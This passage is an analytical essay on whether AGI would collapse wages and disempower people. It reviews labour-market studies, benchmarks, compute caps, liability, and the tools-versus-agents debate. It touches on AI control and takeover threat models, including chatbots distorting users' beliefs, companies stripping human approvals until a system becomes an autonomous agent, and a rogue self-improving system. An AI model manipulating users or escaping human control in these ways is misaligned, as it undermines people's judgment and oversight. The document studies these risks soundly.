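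The comparison with wages "before" AGI is weaker than it looks, because Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power at all. That resembles the first row of the table, not the present. Workers who wanted to copy today's offices and factories in their zone would have to take computers with them, and the rest of the economy could no longer use those computers. In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the related point that workers may benefit from a move from no automation to full automation, but that the benefit is "much less assured" when the move starts from today's partial automation.

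Thompson and colleagues also expect materials such as rare earth minerals to stay scarce. Restrepo concedes that his argument about wages fails if the zone has to compete for such inputs, but replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources too. That helps landowners, but a tenant with no savings receives only the wage.

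A stronger objection is that people will still want some services to come from humans. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sports, where spectators pay to see athletes' struggle and achievement. They add that as people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment. If customers specifically want a person, computing power cannot substitute for one, and the ceiling on that person's wage disappears. The sixth row of the table shows how well this could pay.

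Restrepo responds that people would give up the human touch more readily than they expect. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. He calls other services, such as hospitality and live performance, supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of them and without their price climbing very high. These may stay human, but if they ever paid very well, someone would use the computing power needed to automate them. The case of judges and priests is less clear. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even after AI could do everything. In one simulation, wages rise permanently if a government begins to hold back automation in the fourteenth year, but the lost output grows to nearly all that the economy could have produced. Korinek and Suh doubt that every such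 job would stay human, since AI judges might prove plainly fairer.

The objection seems right about sport and art, but they are a weak basis for an economy. Audiences pay a few athletes and musicians a great deal and most others very little. Human service would support wages broadly only if it employed most people and its customers had money that didn't come from wages.

AI could also spread slowly because of its cost. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. People have adopted chatbots much faster than that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did. But the two aren't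 closely comparable, because opening a chatbot costs a user almost nothing, whereas a company that automates a whole job has to rebuild the work around the software.

Delay can make a large difference to workers during the transition, even though it doesn't change the final outcome. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation gives the economy time to build more machines, which keeps workers scarce. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually when computing power is in short supply. If automation is instead held back by what AI is able to do, people in an occupation can earn a premium until AI learns the last of their tasks, then lose it all at once.

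### Employment since ChatGPT

The best evidence that AI is already replacing some workers comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll provider ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

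Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group is therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%, and base pay has hardly reacted.

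Companies produced the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, which is how Drago and Laine expected replacement to begin. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare occupations by how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude. The study found no such pattern in occupations where users mostly work through tasks with Claude, and employment of workers over 40 even grew a little faster there. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI augments people or substitutes for them, and it suggests that even chatbots do both.

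Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers allow for this, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18% to 9%. Education may be the true cause, or it may only indicate the kind of knowledge that AI has learned from books. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and had been losing that advantage before ChatGPT appeared. The effect is much weaker in national data, where the difference from 2022 to 2024 was only 2% in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13% in the payroll sample.

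Findings from other studies are mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts Johnston and Makridis, who link AI exposure to rising employment across sectors, with Tucker, who finds less hiring of young people in exposed industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job loss in their own totals and cite Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, who also find none. Brookings' review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that particular groups have been harmed.

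The most careful null result comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official employment records. They compared changes in earnings and hours between people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that hadn't. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. According to a summary of the paper, this also holds for early-career jobs and heavy users. Yet employers had reorganized tasks and created new ones, such as checking AI's work. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) warn that headline figures for jobs and wages will miss such changes.

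The Danish and American findings conflict less than they seem to. The Danish results stop two years after ChatGPT's release, when the American national survey also showed no clear effect. The payroll gap has widened since then.

None of this tests what AGI would do, because no one in these studies was competing with AI that could do every part of a job. Current figures are especially hard to interpret because wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise before they fall. People would see stable employment and pay both in an economy where human work stays valuable forever and in one a few years from a collapse. The Danish result is good evidence that chatbots had not cut pay by 2024, but it is not evidence that pay would survive full automation. The American gap isn't conclusive either, since young people could lose ground in a few occupations while human work as a whole stayed valuable.

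### Whole jobs for paying clients

A more direct approach is to measure how much paid work AI can complete by itself. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it.

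When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to results accompanying Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The comparison slightly favors Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project while the others had $50, and it attempted only 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored above 14%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

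Because errors compound, as Aguirre describes, a fairly capable agent can still get a low score. If a project had ten independent steps, raising an agent's reliability at each step from 83% to 93% would raise its success rate on the whole project from about 16% to 48%. The steps in real projects aren't independent or equally hard, but a modest gain in reliability could still multiply the score.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance jobs with the hiring platform Upwork, found in November 2026 that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This fits the early part of Korinek and Suh's curve, where automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The study doesn't show how many clients stopped posting jobs because AI did the work for them.

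Even a perfect score on the index would not mean full automation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Each agent receives a written brief and the necessary files. A freelancer also has to find the client, work out what the client really wants and deal with complaints afterward. If humans still had to do those tasks, whether the tasks paid well would depend on the number of machines. If AI learned to do them too, freelancers could charge no more than the cost of running the AI.

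## Whether people would lose power, and whether keeping AI to tools would prevent it

Full automation could make everyone's labor nearly worthless without everyone losing power, because votes, laws and property might still protect people. Retired people in rich democracies do no paid work, yet they are among the most influential voters. They own houses and shares, they vote more reliably than the young, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions.

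### Power without economic weight

Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections developed while states needed people, as do Drago and Laine. Pensioners live among workers who fund their pensions, expect to draw pensions themselves and have elderly parents. The officials who make the payments and the police who enforce property rights are people too. If nobody's work were needed, pensioners would have no working majority on their side, and software might replace the officials and the police. Retirement is good evidence that a dependent minority can keep its influence among people much like itself, but weak evidence that a whole population could keep its influence if everyone were dependent.

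It is less clear how much influence people get from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. But China has also educated its workforce and remains a one-party state.

Democracies don't always follow the majority either. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with the rich or with organized interest groups, the citizens usually lost, even though the economy could not have run without their labor. Such losses were less common than this may suggest, because average and rich Americans agreed on most of the questions. Still, being needed for their labor evidently doesn't guarantee people much say over policy. Kulveit and colleagues can still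 make the weaker claim that a state which needs its people must at least keep them alive, healthy and willing to work. The American findings don't bear on that claim, which matters most for absolute disempowerment.

Oil states come closest to a real test, but scholars disagree about how their rulers behave. Drago and Laine use a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Eibl and Hertog, who describe two schools of thought. One expects rulers with oil money to buy loyalty through generous welfare, and the other expects them to keep the money and neglect everyone else. Even if the first school is right, people whom a ruler pays to stay quiet are still disempowered in the relative sense.

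Others doubt that oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over as much as two centuries and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalyzed the data and found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980, after many governments had taken over the foreign companies that used to keep much of the profit. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. A government that taxed or owned a dominant AI company would resemble a modern oil state, while a country that bought its AI from abroad would lose its workers' taxes without gaining new income.

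Norway is the usual counterexample, but its government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs Norwegians to pay taxes and staff its ministries. Drago and Laine add that countries with comparable institutions are becoming rarer, since global freedom declined in 2024 for the nineteenth consecutive year. They don't think incentives settle everything, because cultures and governments change slowly, but they expect incentives to determine the outcome in the long run. The oil evidence supports the more modest claim that governments that stop needing their citizens' money are a danger to those citizens, and that the size of the danger depends heavily on existing institutions.

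### What a loyal assistant can and can't do

AI might also defend people's interests, and all three works propose some version of this. Aguirre wants assistants with a fiduciary duty to their users, the kind of loyalty a lawyer owes a client. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could argue for people faster than people can themselves. Drago and Laine imagine agents that each work for one person, using that person's judgment and local knowledge and earning income for them.

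But a loyal assistant doesn't change what institutions are rewarded for. Suppose a landlord and a tenant both have excellent, perfectly loyal AI lawyers. The tenant will understand the lease better and may catch illegal clauses. But if a data center would pay ten times the rent for the same land, the tenant's lawyer has nothing to offer that the landlord wants. Assistants could also help a thousand tenants organize, a real gain because organizing used to be slow and expensive. But organized people still need something to withhold, such as labor, rent, votes or obedience. Loyal AI would therefore do the most good while people still had some of these.

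Researchers have only begun to measure disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of chatbot use, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs or taking over their judgments. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but milder and severe cases combined became more common over time. Users also rated such conversations more highly than others, which suggests that people may not object to losing influence in this way. The study looked at private decisions, however, and did not measure whether governments still respond to citizens.

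For institutions, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. Legal complexity is a rough guide to whether people can still understand the rules they live under. A rise in any of these figures would suggest that AI was doing more, but researchers would still have to show that outcomes had moved away from what people wanted.

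### Caps and liability

Aguirre would prefer never to run the experiment. His plan, which he calls closing the Gates, has separate measures for superintelligence and AGI. To prevent superintelligence, he proposes hard limits on computation, measured in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). No AI output could use more than 10^27 FLOP, including training, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. When he wrote, no company had trained a model with as much computation as the first limit allows. He thinks governments could enforce both limits because one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Chips could also be built to verify their location and to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their license.

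These limits would not prevent AGI. A single system could legally run as fast as 100 to 10,000 human brains, by the estimates of the brain's speed that Restrepo cites. Aguirre accepts that only a very low cap would stop AGI, and he relies on liability instead. Developers of systems with all three of his properties would be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Some executives could also face criminal charges. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of the properties or was reliably controllable. Later, a licensing agency would require companies to prove that the most capable systems were safe before building them.

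He hopes liability would make AGI too risky to build. But courts award damages for injuries, and a company that lawfully replaces its accountants with software hasn't injured them in a way most courts would recognize. Citizens also couldn't sue on the grounds that their government had become less afraid of strikes. Liability would therefore prevent people's slow loss of influence only if the fear of accidents stopped companies from building AGI at all. A developer that could insure itself against accidents might still build it.

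The caps would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a system just under the cap could do what would have taken about 100 times as much computation at the start (2.5^5 ≈ 98). He expects governments to tighten the limits or replace them with rules about capabilities, and sees the caps mainly as a way to gain time.

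### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen made the classic objection to stopping at tools, arguing that agents would beat them in two ways. First, agents act faster and more cheaply. A trading program that waits for a person to approve every order will lose money to one that doesn't. Second, agency makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to examine, run an experiment, look something up or decide to keep working on a problem will usually reach better answers than one that can only use what a person gives it.

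The second point is the bigger problem for Aguirre. If staying in charge only slowed people down, a law could impose the same delay on everyone. But if passive systems are also worse at science and medicine, people would give up more under a ban on agents than he suggests, and anyone who broke the ban would gain more.

Aguirre's answer is to build composite systems instead of one large network that does everything. Engineers would connect many narrower AI components and ordinary programs, and people would monitor what passes between them. No component would come close to AGI, though the whole might be very capable. He admits that this could take more engineering than training one huge network, but hopes limits on computation would make it more practical. The design addresses part of Branwen's second point, because a component could search or run experiments within set limits. It doesn't address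 the first, because its people still take time and cost money. A company could remove their approvals one at a time, without changing any component, until the composite became an AGI in Aguirre's sense.

Tools can also reduce people's influence without becoming agents, as surveillance software does when it makes a government less afraid of protest. Aguirre's definition of a tool requires human control but doesn't specify which humans. He treats concentrated power as a separate problem and suggests public or nonprofit AI developers, payments to people whose data trained the models, and a public fund that owns AI shares and pays dividends. His answer to whether society can manage tools at all is "a clear...maybe."

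### What agents could do by late 2026

The gap between tools and agents depends on how well current agents work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates an agent's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that her own forecast soon seemed too low. In January she guessed that the best agent would reach 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 was then at about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

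The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. The trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent gains are therefore more impressive than some earlier ones that look the same size on the chart.

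In April 2025, Drago and Laine calculated that it would be almost seven years before agents could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and almost nine before they could complete year-long ones, assuming that the length of tasks they could handle doubled every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months, which would shorten those estimates to about four and five years.

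They also predicted that AI would be slower to learn vague work that is hard to judge, and this prediction has held up better. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), included open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

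The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace, because its tasks come from programming and AI research. But the chart is strong evidence against any plan that assumes agents will stay unreliable. In the kind of work METR tests, companies can already give an agent a day's work with a fair chance that it will finish. People are still needed mostly to decide what is worth doing and to judge whether the result is good.

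### Central control or wide access

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of intervention, the first being the measurements above. They also want to limit AI's influence, for instance by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own and taxing the income they generate. They want to strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democracy and through laws and institutions that people can still understand. Finally, they call for research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests, which they say nobody yet knows how to do.

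"Gradual Disempowerment" regards limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, for two reasons. The more profit a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. And if only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. The paper says that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Drago and Laine propose a three-part plan. The first part is to avert catastrophes by making the world harder to attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. The second is to diffuse AI, first as tools that make people more productive and later as agents that each serve one person. The third is to democratize institutions through campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and faster courts and legislatures. They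 would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

For the near term, Drago and Laine agree with Aguirre about what to build. They want developers to work on tools that need a person's direction instead of complete agents, though they admit that this can't keep people competitive forever. They disagree with him about who should control the technology. Aguirre wants regulators to be able to switch off large clusters of chips. He doubts that freely released models would spread power, since a few companies still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives, and he worries that users would strip out the safety measures. Drago and Laine want open models, cheap computing and perhaps eventually an AI chip in every home. Aguirre acknowledges that as chips improve, his limits could come to cover small clusters or even single chips, which could include the home chips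 Drago and Laine want.

Drago and Laine mainly fear that emergency powers will last. They compare proposals to put AI under central control with the Marxist-Leninist promise that a temporary dictatorship would wither away, and they expect a serious AI disaster to make such proposals popular. Aguirre thinks the public will demand his limits only after extensive campaigning or a disaster. He hopes for the campaigning, but a disaster that brought his plan into force could also bring the centralization that Drago and Laine most want to avoid.

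Aguirre answers that regulators would see how much computing a cluster did, but not the data or the models. Several governments could also hold the licensing keys jointly, so that no single one could shut down a rival's machines. He considers this much safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI. Yet he also endorses a more centralized proposal, *A Narrow Path*, under which one international body would run all the most advanced AI development.

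Much of the dispute depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. Drago and Laine argue that if self-improvement is fairly slow, a rogue system would face many other capable systems, so spreading AI widely makes everyone safer. If it is very fast, the first system to start could outgrow all the others, and Aguirre's caps look more sensible. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That is a large effect, but it doesn't by itself show that self-improvement will run away. Much of the "avert" program would be useful under either plan, and it gives no one control of other people's computers.

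### Two cases against stopping at tools

Mechanize, a company founded in 2025 by three former Epoch AI researchers, wants to automate all work. As Drago and Laine note, it estimates that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and it treats that sum as the size of its market. Its founders argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that full automation is both desirable and unavoidable. They note that societies isolated from one another often developed the same technologies, and that inventors have repeatedly reached the same idea at about the same time. They conclude that refusing to build a decisive technology only leaves it to someone else.

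They don't deny that wages could collapse. One founder, Matthew Barnett, has written an article on how AGI could push wages below the level needed to survive, and Drago and Laine cite it to support their own case. Barnett answers that people could live on investments, property and government payments instead. The case for full automation therefore depends on the first dispute, because those incomes are safe only if people without economic power can still defend them.

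Aguirre answers the claim of inevitability by arguing that countries have left some powerful technologies alone, such as genetically engineered soldiers, which no army has tried to breed. But he concedes that armies made that choice themselves, and that attempts to stop a major power from developing something it badly wanted have usually failed. His plan therefore requires at least the United States and China to decide for themselves that superintelligence would be bad for them. That is a demanding condition, though enforcement is easier than it was for most earlier inventions because advanced AI depends on a few chip companies.

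He also argues that people would lose little by waiting. If AGI has some great benefit that tools can't provide, people can still have it later, whereas a disaster could be permanent. Advocates of full automation can fairly object that some people will die in the meantime of diseases AGI could have cured. The strength of this objection depends on how many of those cures tools would find anyway, and on how likely a disaster is.

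In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise, shared by Aguirre and Mechanize, that AI is about to replace people. They compare AI to electricity, which took factories decades to exploit because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking it. They also expect companies to keep people in control because unsupervised systems make expensive mistakes and regulators would insist on it. They oppose strict limits on who can have AI because they think such limits would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

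METR's open-ended tests fit this view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results didn't surprise him. The rapid growth in time horizons fits it less well, though Narayanan and Kapoor have always distinguished what AI can do from how fast companies put it to use. Their account is weakest on what happens once AI stops making the expensive mistakes. Companies would then have little commercial reason to keep paying supervisors. Human control would depend on laws that required it, even where it made companies slower than foreign rivals without such laws.
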